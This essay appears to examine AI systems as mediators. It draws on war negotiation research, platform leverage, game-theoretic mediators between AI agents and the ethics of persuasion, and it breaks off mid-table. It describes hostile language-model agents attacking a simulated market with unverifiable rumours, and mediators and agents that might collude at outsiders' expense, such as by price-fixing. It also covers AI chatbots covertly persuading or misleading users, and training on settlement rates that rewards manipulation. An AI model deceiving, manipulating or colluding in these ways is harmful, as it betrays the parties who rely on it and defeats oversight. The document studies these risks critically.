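*Words of War*, a study of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, compares talks that the warring sides started themselves with talks that outsiders brought about. Outsiders brought about 23% of the negotiations in wars before 1945 and 67% in later wars. Compared with a day without talks, the odds that a war would end were 11.8 times as high on a day of talks the sides had started themselves, but only 2.8 times as high on a day of talks outsiders had brought about.

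Much of the gap probably exists because governments start talks when they are ready to stop fighting. That supports the book's argument that outside pressure brings in parties who are not ready, but it doesn't show that outsiders spoil talks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gap could also exist because outsiders choose the most hopeless wars, but two findings make this less likely. Half of the 151 diplomatic interventions the book examines in wars after 1945 came in the first third of the war, and interventions were no more common when the stakes were higher. Timing and stakes are only rough signs of how hard a war is to settle, so these findings don't rule the explanation out.

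The fighting gives further evidence of insincerity. There were 43% fewer battles during talks that the two sides started, but only 6% fewer during those that outsiders arranged. *Words of War* also examines the 60 days before and after 143 negotiations that failed to end a war. Afterwards, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the country that had been attacked, which had often had less time to mobilise. The shift was strongest after the first failed talks and did not appear when the researcher picked dates at random. In 1849, for example, a French force failed to take Rome from the new Roman Republic. A French envoy negotiated with the republic while reinforcements arrived, and the army then captured the city.

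Parties who suspect such a trick may prefer a weak mediator. *Intervention without leverage* suggests that they choose one to avoid committing fully to the peace process, because a powerful mediator could make it hard to leave talks that are making no progress.

Insincere talks can still be useful. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, argues that parties who begin by "talking the talk" of compromise to satisfy outsiders may set off deeper changes, and gives South Africa as an example. A mediator therefore has a reason not to expel every party that seems to be stalling, but can still make sure that no party gains by it.

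### What leverage an AI mediator could have

A chatbot has no leverage of its own, but the organisation that runs it may have a lot. A marketplace can hold a buyer's payment, move a seller down its search results or close an account. A court can order people to try mediation and turn their settlement into an enforceable order. These organisations could let an AI mediator use such powers, let it mention them, or keep them entirely separate from the conversation. The rest of this section infers from research on wars how leverage might work in these settings.

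A marketplace's leverage is often one-sided. For example, a customer might demand a refund of 40 for goods that had no defects. The seller expects to lose one such case in ten in court and to spend 6 defending it, so refusing costs him 0.1 × 40 + 6 = 10 on average, and he would pay at most 10 to settle. If refusing also lowers his ranking and loses him sales worth 100, he would pay up to 110, so he gives the full refund and the mediator records an agreement.

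At that point the seller can refuse only in theory. The process has become a kind of arbitration, but no one has decided whether the claim is true. A buyer who shops on the site twice a year has much less to lose from a closed account than the seller, so the pressure would regularly favour buyers. On a site for freelance work, it might favour the clients.

Deadlines are harder for a chatbot to use than for a human mediator, who may have to leave to catch a plane. People know the chatbot will still be available tomorrow, so its deadline would have to be tied to a real event, such as a court hearing or the day the marketplace releases the seller's money.

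Stalling may be a bigger problem with AI than with human mediators, because talking to a chatbot takes almost no effort or money. For example, if a card company accepts complaints for only 120 days, a dishonest seller could keep replying politely until the buyer can no longer complain. If a court made AI mediation compulsory, many parties might use it to stall. An online marketplace could remove the incentive by pausing time limits and holding the disputed money until the talks end.

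AI could help most after an agreement is reached. *It ain’t over ’til it’s over* (HD Centre) describes a common complaint that mediators concentrate on getting a deal and then leave. A human mediator who stays involved has to be paid, and peacekeepers cost far more. Software can check every week whether an instalment has arrived or a parcel has left the warehouse. *Peace Mediation in the Age of Geopolitical Contestation* (Ruohomäki, 2024) points out that drones can watch for ceasefire violations in places that are hard to reach.

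Cheap monitoring can replace harsh penalties. Someone who would gain 20 by skipping an instalment, and lose 50 if caught, will pay as long as the chance of being caught is above 40%. If a check is almost certain to catch a missed payment, a penalty of a little over 20 is enough. But frequent checks also produce false alarms. If checks are weekly and one in 50 wrongly reports a breach, a party who keeps every promise has about a 65% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. A person should therefore review an alleged breach before the platform penalises anybody.

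### Which kinds of leverage would make agreements less durable

The most useful distinction for a designer is between leverage that rewards people for signing an agreement and leverage that rewards them for keeping it. Research on wars predicts that the first kind will raise the agreement rate but make agreements somewhat less durable, while the second can raise the rate and make agreements more durable.

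| What the platform or court does | Predicted effect on reaching agreement | Predicted effect on keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives store credit to parties who settle today | More agreements | Worse, once they have spent the credit |
| Lowers the ranking of sellers who refuse | More agreements, some on unfounded claims | Worse, once the seller can move to another site |
| Sets a firm deadline | More agreements | Worse, if the parties leave terms vague to meet it |
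| Orders people to try mediation | More talks, many of them insincere | Little effect |
| Holds the payment until both have performed | More agreements where people fear being cheated | Better |
| Checks compliance after the agreement | Slightly more agreements | Better |

How much durability matters depends on the dispute. Once a customer has received a refund, little of the agreement remains to be carried out, so a marketplace could reward the parties for signing without much risk that the agreement will fail. Rewards are riskier when the parties must keep doing things for each other, as when separated parents have to follow a timetable for years or a supplier has promised monthly deliveries at a price it already regrets.

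Pressure also works differently on people who trust each other. The computer mediator that could threaten American and Turkish students helped distrustful pairs but led to worse agreements among more trusting ones, and the American Bar Association's review found that pressing the parties rarely improved how they felt about the process or each other. An AI mediator that threatens every user with a lower ranking from the start would probably spoil some disputes that a few good questions could have settled. (Persuading people without rewards or threats carries different risks.)

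The main experiments with AI mediators can't test these predictions, because they ended too soon and the mediators had nothing to offer or withhold. The disputes over the basketball jersey ended with the chat, and the charity and hiring groups ended with a decision, so nobody had to keep a promise a month later. A platform could test the predictions at little cost by randomly offering some parties a reward for signing and others the same amount for complying, then counting how many came back with the same dispute within a year.

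## Mediating between AI agents

When two companies let AI agents bargain for them, a third AI system can mediate between the agents by passing on messages and proposing terms, as it would between people. Game theorists also use "mediator" for something stronger, a device that players may let choose their moves for them. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) credits the formal definition to Monderer and Tennenholtz. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that chooses routes for all the drivers who use it, while other drivers choose their own.

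This mediator needs no rewards or threats. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz specify that it can't redesign the game, force anyone to act a certain way, make players pay or remove any of their options. Delegating resembles agreeing to arbitration, because the player gives up control over what happens next. But nobody has to delegate, and in the versions below the mediator's rule is public, so everyone knows beforehand what it will do in each case.

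### Turning a promise into a commitment

Two AI agents have agreed to swap parts that their companies need. Each must decide whether to send its part before it learns what the other has done. If both send, each scores 3, and if neither does, each scores 1. If only one sends, it scores 0 and the other scores 5.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with sending as cooperating and keeping as defecting. Each agent does better by keeping its part whatever the other does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the other sends, and 1 instead of 0 if the other keeps. Both therefore keep their parts and score 1, although they would each have scored 3 if both had sent. Promising to send doesn't help, because an agent that has promised still scores more by keeping its part, and the other agent can work this out. The bicycle buyer who had to pay before delivery faced the same commitment problem.

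A mediator now offers to act for either agent. It sends both parts if both agents delegate, but if only one does, it keeps that agent's part. The table shows the first agent's score.

| First agent's choice | Other agent sends | Other agent keeps | Other agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

An agent never scores less by delegating than by acting alone, and it scores more if the other agent delegates too. Each agent can in effect make a binding promise to send if the other does.

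The rule for a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator sent that agent's part anyway, the other agent could keep its own part and score 5, so delegating would be as risky as sending. Rewards could also produce the swap, but the mediator would have to pay each agent more than 2 for sending, to make up for the 5 it could get by keeping its part.

Even with the right rule, cooperation isn't certain. An agent that expects the other to keep its part for itself scores 1 whether it delegates or not, so two pessimistic agents might both ignore the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues prove that such a mediator makes cooperation possible among self-interested agents, but note that all of them may still defect.

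Talk can be enough to get agents to cooperate in a different kind of game. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) gives the example of the stag hunt, in which both agents do best by cooperating but a lone cooperator does worst. Suppose cooperating together brings each agent 5, cooperating alone brings 0, and not cooperating always brings 3. An agent that believes the other's promise to cooperate has no reason to break its own, because it would get 3 instead of 5.

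If the agents don't believe each other, a mediator can promise 4 to any agent that cooperates alone. Cooperating is then each agent's best choice whatever the other does, so both cooperate and the mediator never has to pay. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe this kind of guarantee. It works in the stag hunt because, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent gains by cheating a partner who cooperates.

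### Whether language models will delegate

Tewolde and colleagues tested six AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models in four games, three times each.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price.

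Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

The models then designed their own mediators. Each proposed a rule for how the mediator would act for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did. The models voted for all the proposals they approved of, then played the game with the winning mediator available. The mediator was therefore a fixed rule, although language models had written and chosen it.

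In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the rules ensured that no player could gain by refusing to delegate when the others delegated. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games.

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with contracts, repetition and reputation. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each does. With repetition, players meet the same partner repeatedly. With reputation, they meet new partners but can see how those partners behaved before. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

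| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with detailed histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, with simple histories | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

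Contracts did best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. One reason is that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not delegate consistently, and in that game a single refusal removes the benefit of cooperating. If only two of the three players contribute, each of those two gets back exactly what it put in. Both unreliable models are absent from 44% of the possible pairs but only 30% of the trios. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

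More capable agents should gain more from a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. The results with mediation and with contracts both rose to about 100%, while the result without any mechanism fell to 2%. The calculation reuses the results of the original games, so it doesn't account for agents learning new ways to cheat.

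Delegating to a mediator is less safe in the traveller's dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Each seller names a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Suppose the mediator names 5 for each seller if both delegate, and 2 if only one does. If both delegate, neither could gain by naming a price independently. But if one delegates and the other independently names 5, the one who delegated earns only 4 and could have earned 6 by naming 4. So delegating is the best choice only for a seller who expects the other to delegate too.

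A mediator that learns its own rule can also drive agents away. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators alongside simple learning agents, which were not language models. When they rewarded a mediator only for the agents' total gain, some agents refused to delegate. Suppose a mediator can get two agents payoffs of 3 each, or 7 for one and 0 for the other. A mediator that maximises the total will choose the second option, and the agent left with 0 would do better alone. They solved the problem by adding each agent's interests to the training as a constraint. Developers who train a mediator to maximise settlements or total savings may need a similar constraint.

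### A market with cheats in it

The games in *CoopEval* are very simple, and the players can't talk. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put a similar mediator into a simulated market where agents could message each other. Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

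The agents again proposed and voted on rules for the mediator. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. Hostile agents that always cheated joined in rounds 51, 101 and 151, until there were 16. Scores are for the average honest agent.

| Mechanism added to free conversation | Total score over 200 rounds |
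|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties and choose new partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Agents can pay to file complaints | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

Contracts had done best in *CoopEval*, but here they did worse than conversation alone. Agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out each contract, and they let many proposals lapse. They also breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Delegating to the mediator took a single step and cost nothing. A company choosing between contracts and mediation should therefore consider how many steps each requires as well as its theoretical guarantees.

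How the mediator helped is less clear. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and honest agents never cheated each other in the remaining trades. Ng and Shen suggest that having a mediator available deterred cheating. But the agents also remembered their partners and met them repeatedly, which gave them a reason to be honest without a mediator. That may be why the market with conversation alone didn't collapse.

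Ng and Shen then used DeepSeek-V3 to run the hostile agents' conversations and tried six sets of instructions. In the most damaging attack, hostile agents mentioned a real trade to one honest agent and added a claim about its partner that nobody could check, for example that it was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made tempting offers they never honoured. Honest agents' total score fell by 13.3%. Guaranteed delivery protects agents that agree to trade, but it can't restore trust between agents that have stopped approaching each other. Those agents may also need a facilitator who can find out whether a rumour is true.

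All these figures come from one run per condition. The first attack appeared to raise honest agents' scores by 14%, so chance could also explain much of the 13.3% drop. The hostile agents had instructions to vote for a mediator that left lone delegators unprotected, but the market's vote took place at the start, before they arrived. It is still unknown whether hostile agents could take over the choice of mediator.

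### Mediating between models by conversation alone

A mediator that can only talk has a harder job, and its results so far are mixed. In *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025), copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, each with several parties and topics. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiated a contract.

Some negotiations had no mediator, and others had one of two GPT-4.1 mediators. The basic one had simple instructions on when and how to step in. The other first looked for specific problems, such as a misunderstanding or an angry exchange, and then compared three possible responses. The table shows how much agreement rose during the conversation, in percentage points.

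| Parties' instructions | No mediator | Basic mediator | Problem-diagnosing mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoid contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Compete | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with having no mediator, the problem-diagnosing mediator helped most when the parties competed. When the parties avoided difficult topics, both mediators seem to have hindered them. Liu and colleagues think frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. Each figure averages only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be chance.

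GPT-4.1 also scored how much the parties agreed, partly on whether they sounded cooperative. People who compared pairs of excerpts ranked them as GPT-4.1 did 91% of the time, but a higher score doesn't mean that the parties would have signed a deal. GPT-4.1's ratings of the mediators' messages were also unrelated to whether agreement then rose faster (a correlation of 0.01), so, as in the disputes between people, a highly rated message doesn't necessarily bring the parties closer to agreement.

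The success of a mediator for AI agents may depend more on good information than on conversational skill, since the AI mediators in *Who Should Know What?* helped only when they were well informed.

### What should carry over from human disputes

The experiments cover only a few of the findings about human mediation, so most of this comparison is inference.

Private information should remain an obstacle, because a buyer's agent has the same reason as the buyer to hide a limit of 120. But a mediator may be able to inspect the agents' software. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a setting, devised by Tennenholtz, in which the players are programs and a mediator can reveal their source code before they act. This makes more agreements stable, because a program can be written to cooperate only if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too.

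A mediator could similarly read both agents' instructions and report only whether their limits overlap. But an owner who expects this can write in a limit of 80 when the real one is 120. Ivanov and colleagues make the related point that developers can program a self-driving car's goals but not what its passengers want. The mediator also can't tell for certain from the instructions what a language model will do.

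Commitment problems also remain, and delegation solves them only for actions that the agents control. A mediator can release a payment and a data file at the same moment, but a long contract, such as one for monthly deliveries of parts over a year, would still need an outside guarantee because the mediator can't make the factory deliver.

Simple go-betweens may be even less useful to AI agents than to people. Fey and Ramsay proved that an elaborate plan can sometimes replace a go-between, and two programs could carry out such a plan in seconds.

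Anger and saving face should matter less between AI agents than between people. An agent that pursues only its owner's gains has no reason to reject a good price because the first offer was insulting. In the jersey disputes, Hale and Gratch's AI mediator did more active listening than the human mediators and asked for clarification more often. Active listening might be wasted on agents, but asking for clarification would still be useful.

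Language models learn from what people write, so they can also behave like angry people, as the one playing the buyer in those disputes did. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found that its simulated disputes fit established sociological theories, though the models may have picked up those theories in training. If the agents' owners have to approve the deal, their pride matters again, because they may resent a mediator for proposing the terms even though an agent won't.

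### Shared models and collusion

An agent with access to the model behind a mediator could rehearse in a way that a person can't, by trying a thousand descriptions of its case and using the one that gets the best proposal. Fixed rules have another advantage here, since the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma works even though both agents know exactly what it will do.

The two agents and their mediator may also be copies of one model, in which case they would tend to make the same mistakes. If both agents misread a clause about delivery dates, a mediator built on the same model would probably miss the error too, whereas a different model might catch it.

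Copies of the same model might also agree too easily. Ivanov and colleagues note that giving all agents the same neural network avoids a conflict of interest between them, because any attempt to exploit another agent also harms the agent that makes it. That is convenient in a simulation, but a company wants an agent that takes its side. If all three systems favor the same split, the company with the stronger case could lose out, and the platform would see only that disputes were settled quickly.

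There is little evidence yet of such an effect. In *CoopEval*, models also played against copies of themselves and still defected, but nobody told them whom they were facing. In one *ProMediate* scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 mediated between parties played by the same model. Agreement rose by 4.7 points, compared with about 9 when either of two OpenAI models mediated. Sharing a model evidently didn't make agreement easier there, although Claude may have been a worse mediator.

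The agents and the mediator could also cooperate at someone else's expense, a risk that Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers cooperate by both charging the highest price. Mediation raised the sellers' average earnings from 2.2 to 4.0, out of a possible 5. This counts as a success in the benchmark because the customers aren't players. Price-fixing is normally hard to sustain because each seller is tempted to undercut the other, but a mediator that acts for both removes that temptation. A marketplace that offers such a mediator to competing sellers would have to stop it from setting their prices.

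## Keeping persuasion from becoming manipulation

A mediator with no money or power still has to change people's minds. The mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed rely on persuasion and trust because they can't order anyone to settle. Reminding a tenant how long a court case can take is clearly acceptable, and lying to her about what the landlord said is clearly not, but much of what mediators do is harder to classify.

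This section uses "manipulation" in the ethical sense, not for the open rewards and threats that conflict researchers often call manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people's decisions without their awareness. Others hold that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal message would. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulating people means trying to give them faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, such as a fear out of proportion to the danger.

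Suppose a tenant wants her deposit of 900 back and the landlord says she ruined the carpet. He has offered 500 and told the mediator in confidence that he could go up to 700. The three accounts differ on five things the mediator might do.

| What the mediator does | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it cause faulty beliefs or emotions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softens the landlord's "she's a liar" to "he remembers it differently" | Yes, unless she knows that it rewords messages | No | Only if she needs to know how hostile he is |
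| Doesn't mention the 700 | No, if she knows that it keeps secrets | No | Only if it implies that 500 is his limit |
| Falsely says he would go to court before paying more than 500 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Lists the settlement that suits the landlord first | Yes, if she doesn't notice the effect | Yes, if the order alone sways her | Only if she takes the order as a recommendation |
| Invents a deadline of five o'clock | Yes | Partly, by rushing her | Yes |

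The second account does not easily cover lies, because the tenant may reason well from the false claim about court and still reach the wrong conclusion. Its defenders must either say that false information also bypasses reason or accept that some lies are not manipulation.

Noggle's account defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, so a mediator who sincerely but wrongly warns a tenant that the landlord will sue is not manipulating the tenant. This account is hard to apply to AI, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, and its developer may never have wanted it to exaggerate. A designer can more easily check for hidden influence, because that depends mainly on what the tenant knew.

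But the hidden-influence account of manipulation can also be too broad. Some option has to come first on any list, and few people notice how the order affects them. Choosing the order at random and telling the parties so at least stops it from consistently favouring one side.

Softening an insult can also change the meaning of a message. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to make angry messages more conducive to a settlement. In one example, a person wrote to a friend who owed them 1,000 dollars, "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" The suggested version included the phrase "As friends" and proposed that they discuss the debt. It removed both the insult and the statement that the friendship was over.

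The sender in *LLMediator* can edit the system's rewording or send the original, so the sender decides what the message says. The recipient has no such protection, but a note that the platform helps people reword their messages would make the influence less hidden. The system could also check that each rewording keeps every demand, threat and refusal.

### What mediators do, and what their standards allow

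In *Mediation's Dirty Little Secret* (2000), the law professor James Coben argued that mediators routinely manipulate and deceive people to get settlements. The article appears in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a course reader from a federal court in New York. Mediators may exaggerate progress early to keep people talking, then warn of a stalemate when a deal is close to get one last concession. Coben also cites two tricks catalogued by the lawyer John Cooley. The mediator can invent a demand that can be dropped later, or let a party believe that a proposal has been passed on when it hasn't.

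Coben's evidence comes from experience, training methods and a show of hands at a conference, where many mediators approved of keeping up the pressure by encouraging parties to skip lunch. This evidence shows that mediators were familiar with such tactics, but not how often they used them.

Coben's article also counted milder techniques as manipulation, such as calling a demand for $100,000 a request for "substantial compensation". Ten years later, in *Trick or Treat*, Coben and Love (2010) accepted that all mediators influence the parties and asked which influence is ethical. They proposed asking whether a move helps the parties understand their choices and decide for themselves, and whether it is free of trickery that disadvantages one side or undermines trust in the mediator. They consider a move more suspect the more secret it is.

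By these standards, serving biscuits is fine because everyone can see them, but secretly pumping the smell of baking into the room is suspect. Careful wording is acceptable if the mediator uses it with both sides. Coben and Love worry more about techniques that an experienced party would recognise and a newcomer wouldn't. For example, a company that has been through hundreds of mediations may know that a long silence is meant to make it talk, while a first-time customer may fill the silence with a concession.

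Professional rules have become stricter since Coben's first article. At that time, Florida already barred court mediators from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but the national standards didn't directly address lying by mediators. The current national standards, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, forbid mediators to knowingly misrepresent a material fact.

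The standards also require self-determination, meaning that each party decides voluntarily, based on free and informed choices. A mediator may not undermine this to raise the settlement rate. Another standard requires impartiality, or freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice. The standards have legal force only where a court or regulator adopts them, but professional bodies continue to endorse them, as the Pennsylvania Bar Association did in May 2025.

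The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 518, issued in October 2025, bars lawyers who serve as mediators from deceiving anyone about the parties' bottom lines or anything else, according to a law blog's summary, Indisputably's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*. A lawyer who represents a client may still bluff about how little the client would accept. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that mediators don't have this freedom because people rely more on someone they believe to be neutral. The American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* adds that candour is particularly important with parties who are less experienced or don't have a lawyer.

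Most users of a consumer chatbot are in that position. The opinion governs lawyers, though, not software companies. A court or marketplace that buys an AI mediator could write the same duties into its contract with the developer. The rule about settlement rates would then be a problem for a developer that trains the system to maximise those rates.

### Whether mediation needs some deception

Cooley defended some deception as part of how mediation works. People who agree to private meetings also agree that the mediator will know things they don't, and that this will affect what the mediator tells them. Cooley called this consensual deception. He also thought ethical rules should allow a "noble lie" that helps the parties and harms nobody, which he compared to telling children about Santa Claus.

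This argument is partly right, because a mediator that repeated every insult and every limit it was told in confidence would be useless. The rule that Casella and colleagues tested also relied on keeping secrets, but everyone could read the rule, and it never required the mediator to say anything false. The argument supports keeping secrets in a way the parties have accepted, but it gives little support for lying to them.

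The noble lie is more tempting when one party is unrealistic. Suppose the tenant insists on 800, although the landlord will pay at most 700 and she could expect only 550 from a court. If the mediator tells her that the landlord will never pay more than 600, she may accept 600, and both will be better off than in court. But the lie also sets the price, because she never learns that the landlord would have paid up to 100 more. An honest mediator could explain her chances in court and propose 625. That might fail where the lie would have worked, but it leaves the decision with her.

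Some mediators also pass off one side's idea as their own, because people tend to value an offer less when it comes from their opponent. To avoid this deception, Coben and Love suggest putting the idea forward as a hypothetical without saying whose it is, or asking the party whether it would like the offer better if the mediator had made it.

Consent is also a limited defence of deception. Coben noted that sophisticated clients expect mediators to deceive them while others don't, so a customer who has never used mediation can hardly have agreed to be deceived. Lies also do harm even when they work, because a mediator known to lie for the sake of peace, like the one in Kydd's model, can't convince anyone when it is telling the truth.

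### How persuasive AI has become

A skilled human mediator can manipulate people too, but AI can do it in thousands of disputes at once, and recent experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

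| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

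In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

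This matters for mediation because a chatbot mediator uses the same kind of text conversation. But the experiments don't show that AI could persuade the tenant to give up 100. Most people have thought less about a policy proposal than about their own deposit, and the tenant knows what the carpet looked like. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers arguing for one side. A mediator whom both sides trust might be more persuasive than a stranger, or might lose that trust as soon as it started arguing for one side.

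The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections held months after a conversation, but much less so about mediation, where a party may sign an agreement the same afternoon. The tenant would still be bound by the price after the arguments for it no longer seemed convincing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point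 and the open conversation moved it by 21.

Hidden influence may still do harm in mediation. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to arise, so its users may have heard few arguments, whereas every message in mediation is about the dispute. A mediator with a hidden preference would combine the constant exposure of the open conversation with the concealed purpose of the covert one, and the study did not test that combination.

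Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. But a court can force people into such conversations by ordering AI mediation, and even on a voluntary platform, someone who wants a refund may have to talk to the mediator to get it.

Knowing that the mediator is an AI may not protect people either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with participants about everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to a person. Many people believed that an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing. A tenant who thinks the same about an AI mediator might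 not correct a wrong summary of her case. But with 900 at stake, she may be more willing to object than someone discussing exercise.

The evidence is less clear on whether an AI shifts opinions when nobody has told it to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations changed people's views even without instructions to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect from purely informational conversations but a large one when researchers told the model to argue a side. Instructions clearly matter, but leaving out an instruction to persuade may not be enough to keep a mediator neutral.

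Training can also make a model more persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes research in which models trained specifically for persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training. The more information the chatbots included in their arguments, the less accurate they tended to be. A developer who rewards a mediator for every settlement may, in effect, be training it to persuade.

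Requiring the system to be truthful seems to help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People rated the model that promoted the theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to promote the theories. The same instruction should discourage a mediator from inventing deadlines, but it wouldn't stop the mediator from giving the tenant ten true reasons to settle and the landlord only two.

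### Three tests for a mediator's messages

Designers need tests they can apply to individual messages. The three below build on Coben and Love's questions and on the standards for self-determination and impartiality, but no study has yet shown how well they work on AI mediators.

1. **Disclosure.** Would the message still give the party a reason to agree if both parties knew how the mediator was trying to influence them, and what it was leaving out or making up to do so?
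2. **Equal treatment.** Does the other side get the same kind of argument, with the same force?
3. **Refusal.** Is it as easy to say no after the message as it was before?

The disclosure test doesn't require the mediator to reveal confidential facts. A mediator can fully explain what it is doing by saying, "I know both your limits and won't tell either of you the other's," and the parties can still accept its proposals after hearing this.

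Disclosing a conflict of interest in general terms isn't enough. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling them that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. The chatbot's advice would hardly have worked if they had been told that the other fund always paid more. A test for manipulation therefore has to focus on the specific fact that must stay hidden for the influence to work.

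Other evidence suggests that people may disapprove of an influence and still yield to it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to participants' physiological readings. After learning this, they rated it as less persuasive, but there was weaker evidence of a change in how much it shifted their attitudes. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings. Well-timed warnings may be more effective. *Whale You Go Green* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative messages but complied less when warned just before they decided.

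For this reason, the operator should apply the tests before the system sends a message, instead of relying on users to protect themselves.

### Applying the tests to one session

In this invented session, the tenant tells the mediator privately that she would accept 550 and needs money for her new flat's rent by Friday. The landlord could still go up to 700, has set no deadline and hasn't threatened to sue. He wants the matter settled before his next tenant moves in. The mediator expected a price of about 625, halfway between their limits, but proposes 600. It softens insults for both parties and has told them so.

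| Mediator's message | Recipient | Survives disclosure? | Equal treatment? | Refusal as easy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
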